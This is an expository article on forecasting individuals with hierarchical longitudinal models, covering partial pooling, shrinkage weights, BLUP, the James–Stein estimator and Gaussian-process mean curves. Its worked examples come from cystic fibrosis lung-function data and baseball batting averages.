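# Using population trends to forecast individuals in hierarchical longitudinal models

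## What other individuals' records can add to a forecast

A hierarchical longitudinal model describes many individuals together over time, using an average course that they all share and each individual's departure from it. Researchers use such models to forecast one patient, athlete or country from that individual's own past and the pasts of all the others in the data. Statisticians also use the terms multilevel, mixed-effects and random-effects models. *Hierarchical Models are Exciting*, a chapter of the online textbook *Bayes Rules!*, uses "hierarchical" as a blanket term for all of these.

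Longitudinal data are repeated measurements of the same individuals. They usually consist of many short records with gaps, unlike a daily temperature series, which is one long, regular record. For example, *Prediction and forecasting models based on patient's history and biomarkers* (Liu, Del Galdo and Houwing-Duistermaat, 2018) uses data from patients with scleroderma, an autoimmune disease that can damage the lungs. The readings were at least six months apart, and patients missed many visits.

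The running example is cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs over many years. Clinics track it with FEV1, the volume of air a patient can blow out in the first second of a forced breath. They usually convert this volume into a score, percent predicted FEV1, which *Cystic Fibrosis Point of Personalized Detection (CFPOPD)* defines as a percentage of the normal value for someone of the same age, race, height and sex. A score near 100 therefore indicates normal lung function.

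Records of this score vary greatly in length. Qvist, Schlüter and colleagues (2019), in *Seasonal fluctuation of lung function in cystic fibrosis*, used a Danish registry with monthly visits and a British one with yearly visits. The median Danish patient had 104 readings and the median British patient had nine. Of the 7,099 British adults in Palma, Keogh and colleagues (2024), *Demographic factors associated with within-individual variability of lung function*, 367 had only one reading. Palma and colleagues also found that average FEV1 fell almost linearly with age, by about 0.038 litres a year in men and 0.035 in women. Single readings vary much more than that slow decline would suggest. Taylor-Robinson, Whitehead and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding the natural progression in %FEV1 decline in patients with cystic fibrosis*, estimated the standard deviation of the short-term scatter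 at 6.3 points, from about 70,000 readings of 479 Danish patients.

### Extrapolating one short record

Suppose a clinic has three yearly readings from a patient, 80, 84 and 85, and wants a forecast for five years after the last visit. A flat line through the average gives 83. The best-fitting straight line climbs by 2.5 points a year and gives 98. A parabola through all three readings turns downward and gives 45. These forecasts differ by up to 53 points, but each curve passes within 3 points of every reading. That is half the usual scatter, so the readings give almost no reason to prefer one curve over another.

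Choosing the straight line in advance still leaves its slope uncertain. If each reading carries independent scatter of 6.3 points, the slope of a line through three yearly readings has a standard error of about 4.5 points a year. The record is then compatible with anything from a fall of 6 to a rise of 11 points a year. An error of one standard error in the slope grows to 27 points by the date of the forecast. A hundred readings would make the slope estimate far more precise, but the choice between a line and a bend would remain. Duan, Clancy and Szczesniak (2014), in *Joint Hierarchical Gaussian Process Model with Application to Forecast in Medical Monitoring*, remark that researchers without a theory to guide them tend to extrapolate with simple functions, which is conservative and often unrealistic.

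### No, complete and partial pooling

Now suppose a registry holds several hundred other patients. Their average score is 74 at the age our patient was at the middle visit, and it falls by 1.5 points a year.

Under no pooling, the forecaster uses only the patient's data and predicts 98, which is close to normal health for someone with a progressive disease. Under complete pooling, the forecaster fits one common model to everybody and predicts 65. This ignores the patient's readings, which average 9 points above the registry's curve. Partial pooling is a weighted compromise between the two. For example, keeping two thirds of the 9-point gap and using the registry's yearly decline gives 71. The two thirds is only a placeholder, since the right share depends on how noisy the readings are, how many there are and how much patients truly differ.

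Bayes Rules shows the same choice with 252 real finishing times from 36 runners in their fifties and sixties who had entered a ten-mile race in several years. A single line fitted to all 252 times shows hardly any trend, with runners slowing by 0.27 minutes a year (80% interval −0.30 to 0.84). Yet when each runner is fitted separately, almost all the lines slope towards slower times. The large differences between fast and slow runners hide the slowing within each of them. Complete pooling can therefore get the shared trend wrong, as well as the individual.

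No pooling fails on runner 1, who happened to get faster over five races. Extended five years to age 62, that runner's own line predicts a time under 75 minutes. The chapter describes 75 to 85 minutes as more reasonable, and its hierarchical model keeps runner 1 fast but shifts the slope towards slowing. There is no race at age 62 to check this against, so the case for the higher figure rests on the other 35 runners and on how little five races can establish.

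The chapter's next example is a new runner with no recorded times. The no-pooling method cannot make a forecast for this runner, but the other two methods can. The hierarchical one predicts that the runner will slow at about the average rate of the 36 runners.

### The population curve as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. Combining it with the data gives a posterior, which favours values that were plausible beforehand and also fit the observations. A population mean curve can serve as a prior for one individual. Before the first visit, the forecaster expects the patient to follow the mean curve, within the usual spread among patients. The forecaster estimates both the curve and the spread from other people's records, whereas a different analyst might have asked an expert for them.

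The spread of patients around the average curve matters as much as the curve itself. In Qvist and colleagues' data, scores averaged about 75 in Denmark and 71 in Britain, with standard deviations of about 25 and 23. Short-term scatter of 6.3 points accounts for only about 6% of the Danish variance. The rest comes from lasting differences between patients and the effects of age. With a prior that wide, even one reading narrows the estimate of a patient's level considerably. But three yearly readings leave the slope uncertain by 4.5 points a year, so if patients' true rates of decline differ by only a point or two, the estimated slope comes almost entirely from the prior. This is why we take our patient's level mostly from the readings and the decline from the registry.

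All this assumes that the patient resembles the population behind the curve, which treatment can make untrue. *Predicting lung function decline in cystic fibrosis* followed 867 patients who took ivacaftor, a drug that acts on the underlying defect in people with a particular mutation. Starting the drug was associated with an estimated gain of 4.89 points in the score and a yearly decline that was 0.14 points slower. A mean curve from earlier records would therefore be about five points too low for a similar patient starting the drug today.

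### Gaussian processes

Assuming that lung function declines in a straight line made the arithmetic above easy, but the decline may not be linear. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves, lets the forecaster model the decline without choosing its shape in advance.

The prior can be drawn as hundreds of curves of lung score against age, scattered around the population mean curve. Once the patient's readings are plotted, every curve that passes far from them is erased. The remaining curves run close together near the readings and spread out at later ages, where there are no readings to narrow them down. Their average is the forecast, and their spread is its uncertainty. Distill's *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes* (2019) describes the general problem that potentially infinitely many functions fit a given set of points, which the Gaussian process deals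 with by giving each a probability.

Two ingredients define the bundle. The mean function is its centre. The covariance function is the rule that says how strongly the values at two times are related. A common choice for times t and t′ is

k(t, t′) = a² exp(−(t − t′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here the amplitude a sets how far the curves stray from the mean, and the length-scale ℓ sets how slowly they change. The correlation between values is 0.61 at one length-scale apart and about 0.01 at three.

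"Gaussian" means that the values of the curve at any set of times are assumed to jointly follow a normal distribution. This makes forecasting a short calculation, which *Introduction to Gaussian Processes* works through for a single exact observation. Suppose the mean is 0, the variance is 1, and the observed value is 1.2. If the correlation between the values at the observed and future times is 0.9, the forecast is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44. A correlation of 0.95 raises the forecast to 1.14 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.31. With a correlation of 0.3, the forecast is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.95, only slightly below the 1 it would be with no observation.

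Under most common covariance functions, correlation falls with distance in time, so the forecast moves back toward the mean function as the horizon lengthens. Duan and colleagues conclude that a good long-range forecast needs a good mean function. Many applications set the mean function to a constant, which makes a patient's forecast return to a flat line. Using the population mean curve instead makes the forecast return to a realistic decline.

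### Measuring forecast error

Whether pooling helps has to be tested on data, usually by hiding the later observations, forecasting them and comparing the forecasts with the actual values. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) call the last observation available to the model the forecast origin and the period after it the horizon. They warn against judging forecasts by how good they look on a plot, and recommend comparing them with simple benchmarks. The simplest is the naïve forecast, which repeats the last observed value (85 for our patient). No method can truly beat the naïve forecast for a random walk, a series that moves by unpredictable steps from its last value.

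The error is the gap between the observation and the forecast. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the size of the gaps and ignores their direction. In an example from the textbook chapter *Error measures*, forecasts of 10 and 6 are equally wrong when the outcome is 8. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared gaps, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is its square root, which is in the original units. Squaring gives large misses more weight. Three misses of 4 points each give an MAE of 4 and an RMSE of 4, whereas misses of 1, 1 and 10 give the same MAE but an RMSE of 5.8. All three measures depend on the scale of the data, according to training slides from DHIS2, a health-information platform. An RMSE in litres therefore can't be compared with one in percentage points.

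Forecast intervals need a separate measure, coverage, which is the share of later observations that fall inside them. For 95% intervals, coverage should be near 95%, and lower coverage means that the forecaster was overconfident. Width matters too, because very wide intervals can reach full coverage and still be useless. A Gaussian process can give an interval for the patient's underlying curve, but readings scatter around that curve, so an interval for the next reading has to include the measurement noise.

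### Forecasting with and without a record

A method can forecast well for people who are partly observed and poorly for people who have no record yet, or the reverse. Schulam and Saria (2016) report figures for both cases in *A Framework for Individualizing Predictions of Disease Trajectories by Exploiting Multi-Resolution Structure*. They used 4,992 readings from 672 scleroderma patients, and the score was again a percentage of a normal value, this time of the total volume a patient can forcibly breathe out. One comparison model used only sex, race and two antibodies, so it forecast every patient as if no reading existed. Another kept the same form of mean curve and added a Gaussian process for the patient's own deviation.

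| MAE, in points, by period of follow-up | Years 1–2 | Years 2–4 | Years 4–8 | Years 8–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No readings from the patient | 12.78 | 12.73 | 12.40 | 12.14 |
| One year of readings | 5.49 | 7.70 | 9.67 | 10.71 |
| Two years of readings | | 5.88 | 8.65 | 10.02 |
| Four years of readings | | | 6.00 | 8.88 |

Without any readings from the patient, the error is about 12 to 13 points no matter how far ahead the forecast is. One year of readings cuts it by 57% over the following year, but by only 12% beyond the eighth year. A longer record reduces the error both because it contains more readings and because the latest reading is closer to the forecast period, but the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Schulam and Saria also measured error against a smoothed version of each patient's later course, an easier target than the raw readings.

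They kept all of a patient's data out of the estimation before forecasting that patient, as a fair test on new individuals requires. Duan and colleagues tested only the second task, forecasting the rest of a partly observed record. They took 38 cystic fibrosis patients, hid the later half of the record for 19 of them, and included the earlier halves when estimating the population curve. Shifting that curve up or down to each patient's level gave forecasts of the lung score with an RMSE of 10.63. Adding a Gaussian process for the individual's deviation reduced the RMSE by a fifth, to 8.47. The sample is small, and the fuller model also used records of acute lung attacks, which may account for some of the gain.

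A patient's past measurements also become less predictive over time, at a rate that depends on the disease and the measure. Among the Danish patients studied by Taylor-Robinson and colleagues, a baseline score explained 63% of the variability in scores one year later, 40% after three years and about 30% after five. Even after five years, the baseline score is informative enough to include in a forecast, but explains far too little to be used alone. The forecaster has to combine the population trend with the individual's past departure from it, and weigh the two again at every horizon.

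## How an individual's record is weighed against the population

In the cystic fibrosis forecast, partial pooling kept two thirds of the patient's 9-point lead over the registry. The two-thirds figure is a placeholder that a short calculation can replace.

### The weight for a level

The first case is a quantity that stays constant over time, such as a patient's level during a stable period. The patient's true level differs from the population mean M by a deviation d, and the average of d² across the population is the between-individual variance A. The clinic takes n readings with independent noise of variance σ². Their average differs from the true level by an error e with variance v = σ²/n.

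The clinic sees only the sum d + e, the gap between the patient's average and the population mean. If it keeps a share w of that gap, the estimate is M + w(d + e), which misses the true level by we − (1 − w)d. The expected squared error is therefore

w²v + (1 − w)²A

A larger share lets in more noise, and a smaller one throws away more of the true deviation. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best share, the shrinkage weight:

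w = A / (A + σ²/n)

This argument uses only variances. If the deviations and the noise are also normally distributed, the posterior mean from Bayes' rule is the same estimate. The book chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* works through the derivation.

For example, suppose true levels have a variance of 100 across individuals, the noise in each reading has a variance of 50, and one person's three readings average 60 against a population mean of 70. The noise variance of that average is 50/3, or 16.7, so the weight on the person's own average is 100/116.7 = 0.857. The estimate is 70 − 0.857 × 10 = 61.4. With a single reading of 60, the weight would be 0.667 and the estimate 63.3.

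In the cystic fibrosis example, a weight of two thirds on the patient's own average is too low for estimating their present level. Scatter of 6.3 points corresponds to a variance of about 40, or 13 for an average of three readings. The Danish scores had a standard deviation of about 25. Even if age and scatter explained half of that variance, about 310 would remain between patients, giving a weight of 0.96. The same weight would not suit a forecast five years ahead, because the Danish patients' scores drifted away from their baselines over the years.

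Shrinkage, which pulls estimates toward the population value, can reverse a ranking because the weight differs between records. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) estimated how common toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, was in 36 cities in El Salvador. The top city had 29% more cases than expected, with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and the second had 21% more, with a standard error of 4 points. Shrinkage cut the first figure to 3.5% and the second to 19%.

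### The weight for a slope

Slopes matter more for extrapolation, because an error in the slope grows with the horizon. The formula for the weight stays the same, but v is now the sampling variance of the individual's fitted slope. For a straight line this is

v = σ² / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t − t̄ is the time between a reading and the middle of the record. For yearly readings at years 0 to 4, the sum is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. With a noise variance of 50, v is 5. If true slopes vary between patients with a variance of 1, the weight is 1/(1 + 5), or one sixth. This is exact when the forecaster has no prior information about the patient's level (a flat prior).

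Suppose the patient's own line falls by 5 points a year and the population's by 2. The partially pooled slope is −2 − 3/6 = −2.5 points a year. Over the next five years, the forecast change is −25 points with no pooling, −12.5 with partial pooling and −10 with complete pooling. The partially pooled forecast of the change is close to the population's, even though the same five readings have a weight of 0.91 in the estimate of the patient's level.

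| Yearly readings | Weight for the level (A = 100) | Weight for the slope (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The length of the record affects the slope weight more than the number of readings does. Five readings spread over eight years would raise the weight from 0.17 to 0.44, while five readings within a single year would lower it to about 0.01. A clinic therefore can't learn much about a patient's long-term decline by measuring more often for a few months. For the same reason, the five races run by runner 1 in Bayes Rules determine the runner's level far more precisely than the slope.

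### Expected errors of the three kinds of pooling

No pooling sets w to 1 and has an expected squared error of v. Complete pooling sets w to 0 and has an expected squared error of A. Partial pooling with the best weight reduces the error to Av/(A + v), which is smaller than both v and A. These formulas assume the population mean is known; estimating it adds some error to complete and partial pooling.

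| Expected squared error | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, three readings | 16.7 | 100 | 14.3 |
| Slope, five yearly readings | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Change over the next five years, from that slope | 125 | 25 | 20.8 |

Estimating without pooling does better than complete pooling when v is smaller than A, meaning that the noise in the individual's own estimate is smaller than the differences between individuals. In this example, one reading is enough for the level. The slope needs nine yearly readings, and complete pooling does better with fewer.

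Partial pooling helps most when v and A are equal, where it halves the error of either alternative. When v and A are far apart, it hardly improves on the better alternative. In the table, it cuts the better alternative's error by about a seventh for the level and a sixth for the slope.

The weight on the individual's record doesn't have to be exact. Any weight between 0 and twice the best weight gives a lower expected error than complete pooling, and any weight between (A − v)/(A + v) and 1 gives a lower expected error than no pooling. For the three-reading level, the second range is 0.71 to 1. However, the forecaster must estimate A and σ² from the data, and a bad estimate can push the weight outside these ranges.

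### The mixed-effects model and its predictor

Real records have irregular visits, and an individual's level and slope need estimating together. Laird and Ware (1982), in *Random-Effects Models for Longitudinal Data*, set out a model that handles both:

yᵢ = Xᵢα + Zᵢbᵢ + eᵢ

- yᵢ is the list of individual i's readings.
- α holds the population parameters, here the starting level and slope of the mean curve. Xᵢ is a known table with one row per reading, which turns them into the population value at each visit. For a straight line, each row contains a 1 and the time of the visit.
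- bᵢ holds the individual's deviations from those parameters, and Zᵢ turns them into a deviation at each visit. The bᵢ have mean zero and covariance matrix D, the many-parameter version of A.
- eᵢ is the measurement noise, with covariance matrix Rᵢ. With independent noise of equal variance, Rᵢ has σ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The readings of one individual then have the covariance matrix Vᵢ = Rᵢ + ZᵢDZᵢᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The estimate of the individual's deviations is

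b̂ᵢ = DZᵢᵀVᵢ⁻¹(yᵢ − Xᵢα̂)

The calculation begins on the right, with the gaps between the person's readings and the estimated population curve. Multiplying by Vᵢ⁻¹ discounts those gaps for noise and for correlation among the readings. Multiplying by DZᵢᵀ then converts the result into the person's estimated deviations in level and slope. The forecast for a future time is the population value plus the person's estimated deviation at that time. If individuals differ only in level, the formula reduces to w times the average gap.

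The matrix form also lets the patient's starting level affect the slope estimate, which two separate weights cannot do. Suppose the level at year 0 has a prior variance of 100, independent of the slope, instead of a flat prior. The weight on the patient's own slope rises from 0.17 to 0.19, and each point by which the fitted line starts below the population curve lowers the estimated slope by a further 0.015, because a line that starts too low by chance also tends to have too high a slope. If our patient's line starts 10 points low, the slope estimate moves from −2.5 to −2.7.

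Laird and Ware applied the model to about 200 schoolchildren whose FEV1 was measured before, during and after an air pollution alert. Each child had two deviations, one for baseline and one for average change afterwards. They used the second to identify the 20 children with the largest declines, and found that many had developed a cold. They also pointed out that Xᵢ and Zᵢ need not match, so a detailed population curve can be combined with very simple individual deviations.

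The analyst still has to choose what goes into Zᵢ. If it contains only a column of ones, every patient's curve runs parallel to the population's, however much data that patient has. Ogden (2024), in *Adaptively-structured mixed models for simple clustered data*, objects that analysts often make this choice for convenience or because their software offers it. Her alternative uses the data to estimate the typical shapes of individuals' deviations from the population curve, while keeping the same kind of predictor.

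Statisticians call b̂ᵢ the best linear unbiased predictor, or BLUP. The animal breeder Charles Henderson published equations for it in 1950 to estimate the genetic merit of livestock. His equations are the ordinary least-squares equations with one extra term, the inverse of the between-individual covariance matrix. As the variance between individuals grows without limit, this term goes to zero and the equations give the unpooled estimates.

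*That BLUP is a Good Thing* (Robinson, 1991) explains the name "best linear unbiased predictor" (BLUP). The predictor is linear because it is a weighted sum of the readings, and best because no other linear unbiased predictor has a lower mean squared error. Statisticians conventionally use "predictor" rather than "estimator" for quantities that vary randomly between individuals. "Unbiased" means only that the estimates and the true deviations have the same average over the population. But for individuals with a given nonzero true deviation, the average estimate is closer to zero than the true deviation is.

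In the slope example, if the model is right, patients whose own fitted slope is −5 have true slopes that average −2.5, so the forecast is correct on average for them. But patients whose true slope is −5 also receive estimates that average −2.5, which systematically understate their decline.

Robinson's example has nine cows from four sires in three herds. All daughters of sires A, B and C yielded 110 units, and all daughters of sire D yielded 100. Without shrinkage, A, B and C are each estimated to be 10 units better than D. Robinson assumed that the variance between sires was a tenth of the noise variance, which gave estimated merits of 0.40, 0.52, 0.76 and −1.67 for A, B, C and D. Sire C ranks first because it had two daughters, whereas A and B had one each. The same method underlies the Kalman filter for tracking moving systems, kriging for estimating ore reserves and credibility theory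 for setting insurance premiums.

### The James–Stein result and batting averages

All of this assumes that the individuals come from a population with a certain spread. Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that shrinkage can lower total error without that assumption. Suppose N individuals each have one estimate zᵢ, with independent normal noise of the same known variance σ₀². Let z̄ be the average of these estimates and S the sum of their squared distances from it. The James–Stein estimate is

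z̄ + (1 − (N − 3)σ₀²/S)(zᵢ − z̄)

The first bracket replaces w. When the estimates vary about as much as noise alone would cause, S is small and shrinkage is strong. The further apart the estimates are, the larger S is and the more of its own value each individual keeps. With four or more individuals, the shrunken estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the unpooled ones, whatever the true values are.

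The proof is easiest for shrinkage toward zero with a noise variance of 1, where the estimate is (1 − (N − 2)/S)zᵢ and S is the sum of the zᵢ². For any set of estimates, the expected total squared error is their expected squared distance from the zᵢ, minus N, plus twice the sum of their covariances with the zᵢ. For the unpooled estimates, this is 0 − N + 2N = N. Shrinkage increases the first term by the expected value of (N − 2)²/S and reduces the last term by twice that amount. The total is therefore N minus the expected value of (N − 2)²/S, so it is less than N whenever N is greater than 2.

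Estimating the weight in this way adds little error. With ten individuals and a between-individual variance equal to the noise variance, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* puts the expected error 20% above that of a forecaster who knows the variance exactly.

Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 major league baseball players, each with 45 at-bats (attempts that count toward the batting average) early in the 1970 season. They forecast each player's batting average, the share of at-bats that end in a hit, over the rest of the season. Albert (2024) recounts in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* that they began with Roberto Clemente as a deliberately extreme case, then looked for others with exactly 45 at-bats so that the noise would be equal.

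The estimated weight on each player's own early average was only 0.21. Those averages ran from .156 to .400, and the James–Stein forecasts from .239 to .290. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01 on the scale that Efron and Morris used to equalise the noise, and the James–Stein forecast was closer than the early average for 15 of the 18 players. Albert gives the totals in plain batting averages as 0.077 and 0.022. The two forecasts were almost equally far off for Clemente, who went on to bat .346. His early average of .400 was .054 too high, and the James–Stein forecast of .290 was .056 too low.

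This is strong evidence against relying on 45 at-bats alone, but it barely distinguishes partial pooling from complete pooling. Forecasting .265, the group's early average, for all 18 players would have given a total error of about 0.024. Efron and Morris also say they chose their examples because they expected the method to work well on them.

Shrinkage gave more mixed results in a larger test. *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) used the first three months of the 2005 season to forecast batting averages in the remaining three, starting from 567 players. Brown measured squared error, subtracted the noise in the later averages, and scaled the results so that using each player's own average had an error of 1. Using the overall mean for every player had an error of 0.85. James–Stein reduced the error to 0.53, but two other shrinkage methods had errors of 0.90 and 0.88,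 worse than the overall mean.

Those two methods failed because they underestimated the variance between individuals. Pitchers bat much worse than other players and have far fewer at-bats. Methods that give more weight to long records therefore relied mostly on good batters with similar averages, and shrank every player's estimate almost completely to the group mean. Among non-pitchers alone, the group mean scored 0.38 and the shrinkage methods scored between 0.36 and 0.40, so partial pooling improved little on the group mean.

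The length of the record mattered as the formula predicts. With one month of data, Brown found no method that predicted better than the mean of each group. With five months, the non-pitchers' own averages did almost as well as their group mean, and some of the shrinkage methods did noticeably better than both.

Shrinkage can also pull an individual's estimate toward a point on a curve. The chapter on the James–Stein estimator uses kidney scores from 157 volunteers, which decline with age. One 55-year-old volunteer scored −0.01, while the fitted line gives −1.46 at that age. If the noise variance is 1, the formula keeps 70% of the gap between the score and the line, giving an estimate of −0.45. A longitudinal forecast can shrink an individual's estimate toward the population mean curve in the same way.

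### Unusual individuals

The main objection to shrinkage is that it pulls estimates for truly exceptional individuals too far toward the population mean. For an individual whose true deviation from that mean is d, the expected squared error is w²v + (1 − w)²d², where w is the weight given to the individual's own record and v is the sampling variance of the estimate from that record alone. This error grows without limit as d increases, whereas without pooling it stays at v. The average error over the population can therefore be low even when the error for a few people is large.

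With the best weight, partial pooling has a lower expected squared error than no pooling for everyone whose d² is below 2A + v. In the three-reading example, that covers true levels within 14.7 points of the mean, or 86% of a normally distributed population. For the other 14%, their own averages are more accurate. A patient whose true level is 40, which is 30 points below the mean, has an expected squared error of 31 under partial pooling and 17 under no pooling.

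Pooling gives a lower expected squared error for any patient whose true slope is within 2.6 points a year of the mean, which covers over 99% of patients. Even for a patient whose true loss is 5 points a year, an unpooled forecast is only slightly better, with an expected squared error in the slope of 5, compared with 6.4 with pooling. However, unpooled slopes can be too high or too low, whereas the pooled forecast for such patients is on average 12.5 points too optimistic after five years. This is a serious fault if the clinic wants to use the forecasts to find the patients who are declining fastest.

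A simulation in the same chapter shows this trade-off with ten individuals, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, James–Stein estimation lowered the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. It reduced the error for each of the nine but nearly doubled it for the individual at 4, from 1.08 to 2.04.

One option is to limit how far shrinkage can move any estimate, which Efron and Morris call limited translation. The forecast follows James–Stein until it differs from the individual's own estimate by a fixed number of standard errors, then stays at that limit. With a limit of one standard error, .066 in the baseball data, Clemente's forecast becomes .334 instead of .294 (the chapter's figure on the untransformed scale), and the method loses about 10% of its overall advantage. A tighter limit of 0.68 standard errors reduces the largest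 possible expected error for one player from 4.60 times the noise variance to 1.52, and keeps 80% of the expected improvement.

An individual's combination of level and slope can also be unusual even when neither is unusual alone. Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, extend the limit on shrinkage to several quantities at once by measuring the individual's overall distance from the mean. In their calculation for three quantities, giving up 10% of the average reduction in error from shrinkage is enough to make the error level off for individuals far from the mean. Estimates for those close to the mean are slightly less accurate than under full shrinkage.

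A forecaster can't tell from the early record alone which players are unusual. Thurman Munson batted .178 early in the 1970 season and .316 afterwards. His forecast was the worst of the 18 under every method, and limiting the shrinkage made it worse by keeping it closer to a bad start that was mostly chance. On the equalised scale, his error was 2.17 with no pooling, 1.08 with full shrinkage and 1.49 with the tighter limit. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, and a forecaster with that kind of information can include it in the model directly.

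Another option is to change the prior. A normal prior makes very large deviations almost impossible, so the pull toward the mean grows in proportion to the gap. A heavy-tailed prior, such as Student's t distribution, allows for a few extreme individuals, so it attributes a smaller share of the gap to noise when the gap is very large. In the three-reading example, the normal prior pulls an average 30 points from the mean back by 4.3 points, and one 60 points away by 8.6. A t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same variance pulls them back by only about 2.4 and 1.3 points.

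The forecaster can also learn the shape of the prior from the data. Brown did this with a rule that adds to each player's own estimate its noise variance times the slope of the logarithm of the density of all players' estimates. The density rises toward nearby clusters of players, so the rule moves the estimate toward them, and a separate cluster far from the overall mean keeps its own centre. This method had the lowest error on the full data, 0.51, because it left the weakest batters, mostly pitchers, near their low averages. But it needs many individuals. On the 81 pitchers alone, its error was 0.21, compared with 0.13 for forecasting the pitchers' mean for each of them.

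## Estimating the population mean curve in two stages or in one

The shrinkage formulas take the population mean as known, but in practice forecasters have to estimate it from the same noisy, irregular records they use for everything else. They can estimate the mean curve first and then model individuals' deviations from it, or estimate both together. The choice matters most for long-range forecasts, which rely mainly on the mean curve.

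### Smoothing first, then modelling the deviations

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2006), in *Gaussian Process Functional Regression Modelling for Batch Data*, treat individual i's readings as the sum of a mean curve and a deviation:

yᵢ(t) = μᵢ(t) + τᵢ(t)

The mean curve μᵢ(t) depends on fixed characteristics of the individual, such as height or sex. The deviation τᵢ(t), which here includes the measurement noise, is a Gaussian process with mean zero. Shi and colleagues say that the likelihood of the whole model is not hard to write down, but that maximising it is tedious and may run into computational problems. They therefore estimate the mean curve and the deviation one after the other.

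Shi and colleagues build the mean curve from B-splines. A B-spline is a smooth bump made of short polynomial pieces, and it is zero outside a limited stretch of time. They place overlapping bumps along the time axis, multiply each by a coefficient and add them up. Raising one coefficient lifts the curve near that bump and leaves the rest unchanged, so the sum can follow almost any smooth shape. They found 20 bumps sufficient for their examples.

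The estimation has four steps:

1. Smooth each individual's readings separately, which gives every individual a list of 20 coefficients. Stack these lists as the rows of a table C.
2. Put the individuals' characteristics into the rows of a table U, and regress the coefficients on them by least squares: B̂ = (UᵀU)⁻¹UᵀC.
3. For an individual with characteristics u, compute the coefficients uᵀB̂ and add up the bumps to get the mean curve.
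4. Subtract the mean curve from each individual's readings and fit a Gaussian process to what remains.

If U contains only a column of ones, step 2 averages the coefficients, and the mean curve is the average of the smoothed curves. Adding sex to U gives men and women separate average curves.

Shi and colleagues used the method to predict the height of the body's centre of mass in eight paraplegic patients, who each stood up five times. The mean curve depended on the patient's height, weight and sex, and the Gaussian process on 14 other measurements, such as the forces under the feet. When they left one patient out of the estimation, the average RMSE for that patient was 14.7 mm, compared with 41.0 mm for a Gaussian process without a mean curve. They left out each of the other patients in turn and found similar results for all but one, an unusually tall and thin woman. For her, the mean curve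 increased the error from 51.7 to 62.8 mm. The regression on the three characteristics was estimated from only seven other people, none of whom closely resembled her.

### Where the two-stage method breaks down

The first step needs a fairly complete record from every individual. Konzen, Cheng and Shi (2021), in *Gaussian Process Functional Data Analysis*, give the least-squares formula for an individual's coefficients. It has no unique solution if the individual has fewer readings than there are bumps, or if a bump falls entirely in a period without visits. A patient followed from age 10 to 20 therefore provides no coefficients for later ages, but the regression in step 2 needs every coefficient from every individual. By default, the software that Konzen and colleagues describe uses one bump for every five time points, up to 23 bumps. The median British cystic fibrosis patient, with nine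 readings, would get fewer than two. A roughness penalty makes the formula solvable with fewer readings, but then the penalty determines much of the curve's shape.

Leroy, Latouche and colleagues (2020), in *MAGMA*, go further and say that the method works only if all individuals share the same observation times. That is true of the software they tested, but B-splines themselves can handle different visit times if each record is dense and covers the whole period. Clinical records rarely meet both conditions.

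Step 2 also gives every individual's coefficients equal weight, whether they come from 104 readings or nine.

The other problem is that step 4 treats the estimated mean curve as if it were the true one. The estimated curve was fitted to the same data, so it lies closer to them than the true curve does, and the deviations from it are too small. Suppose five patients have levels of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. Their average squared distance from their own mean of 70 is 50. The unbiased estimate of the variance divides by four instead of five and gives 62.5, so treating the mean as known makes the variance 20% too low. With 20 patients, the shortfall is only 5%.

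Leroy and colleagues criticise the method for ignoring uncertainty about the mean curve. This criticism is right about step 4 but not quite fair to the forecasts, because Shi and colleagues multiply the forecast variance by 1 + uᵀ(UᵀU)⁻¹u to allow for that uncertainty. With 20 individuals and no characteristics in the model, the factor is 1.05. However, its derivation assumes that every individual contributes to the mean curve at every time, so it is the same at ages where 20 patients have readings and at ages where only two do.

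### One stage: a Gaussian process for the mean curve

Leroy and colleagues' method, Magma, treats the mean curve as another unknown curve with its own prior:

yᵢ(t) = μ₀(t) + fᵢ(t) + εᵢ(t)

The mean curve μ₀ is a Gaussian process with prior mean m₀ and covariance matrix K at the observed times. The deviation fᵢ is a Gaussian process with mean zero, and εᵢ is the measurement noise. Let Ψᵢ be the covariance matrix of fᵢ and εᵢ together, which describes how far individual i's readings scatter around the mean curve. Given these matrices, the posterior distribution of the mean curve is normal, with covariance and mean

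K̂ = (K⁻¹ + Σ Ψᵢ⁻¹)⁻¹

m̂₀ = K̂ (K⁻¹m₀ + Σ Ψᵢ⁻¹yᵢ)

A precision is the inverse of a variance. The first formula adds up the precision of the prior and the precision that each individual contributes. The second averages the prior mean and the individuals' readings, weighting each by its precision.

At a single age, the matrices become ordinary numbers. The earlier example had a variance of 100 between individuals and 50 for the noise, so one reading varies around the mean curve with a variance of 150. The prior for the mean curve is vague, with mean 0 and variance 2,500. If 20 patients each have one reading at this age and the readings average 70, the total precision is 20/150 + 1/2,500 = 0.134. The estimate of the mean curve is then 69.8, with a variance of 7.5. If only two patients have a reading and these also average 70, the estimate is 68.0, with a variance of 73.

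The weights also keep patients with long records from dominating the mean curve. If each patient's level is constant, the average of 104 readings varies around the mean curve with a variance of 100 + 50/104, or about 100.5, compared with 150 for a single reading. A patient with 104 readings therefore gets only about 1.5 times the weight of a patient with one. Fitting the curve to all the readings as one pool would give that patient 104 times the weight.

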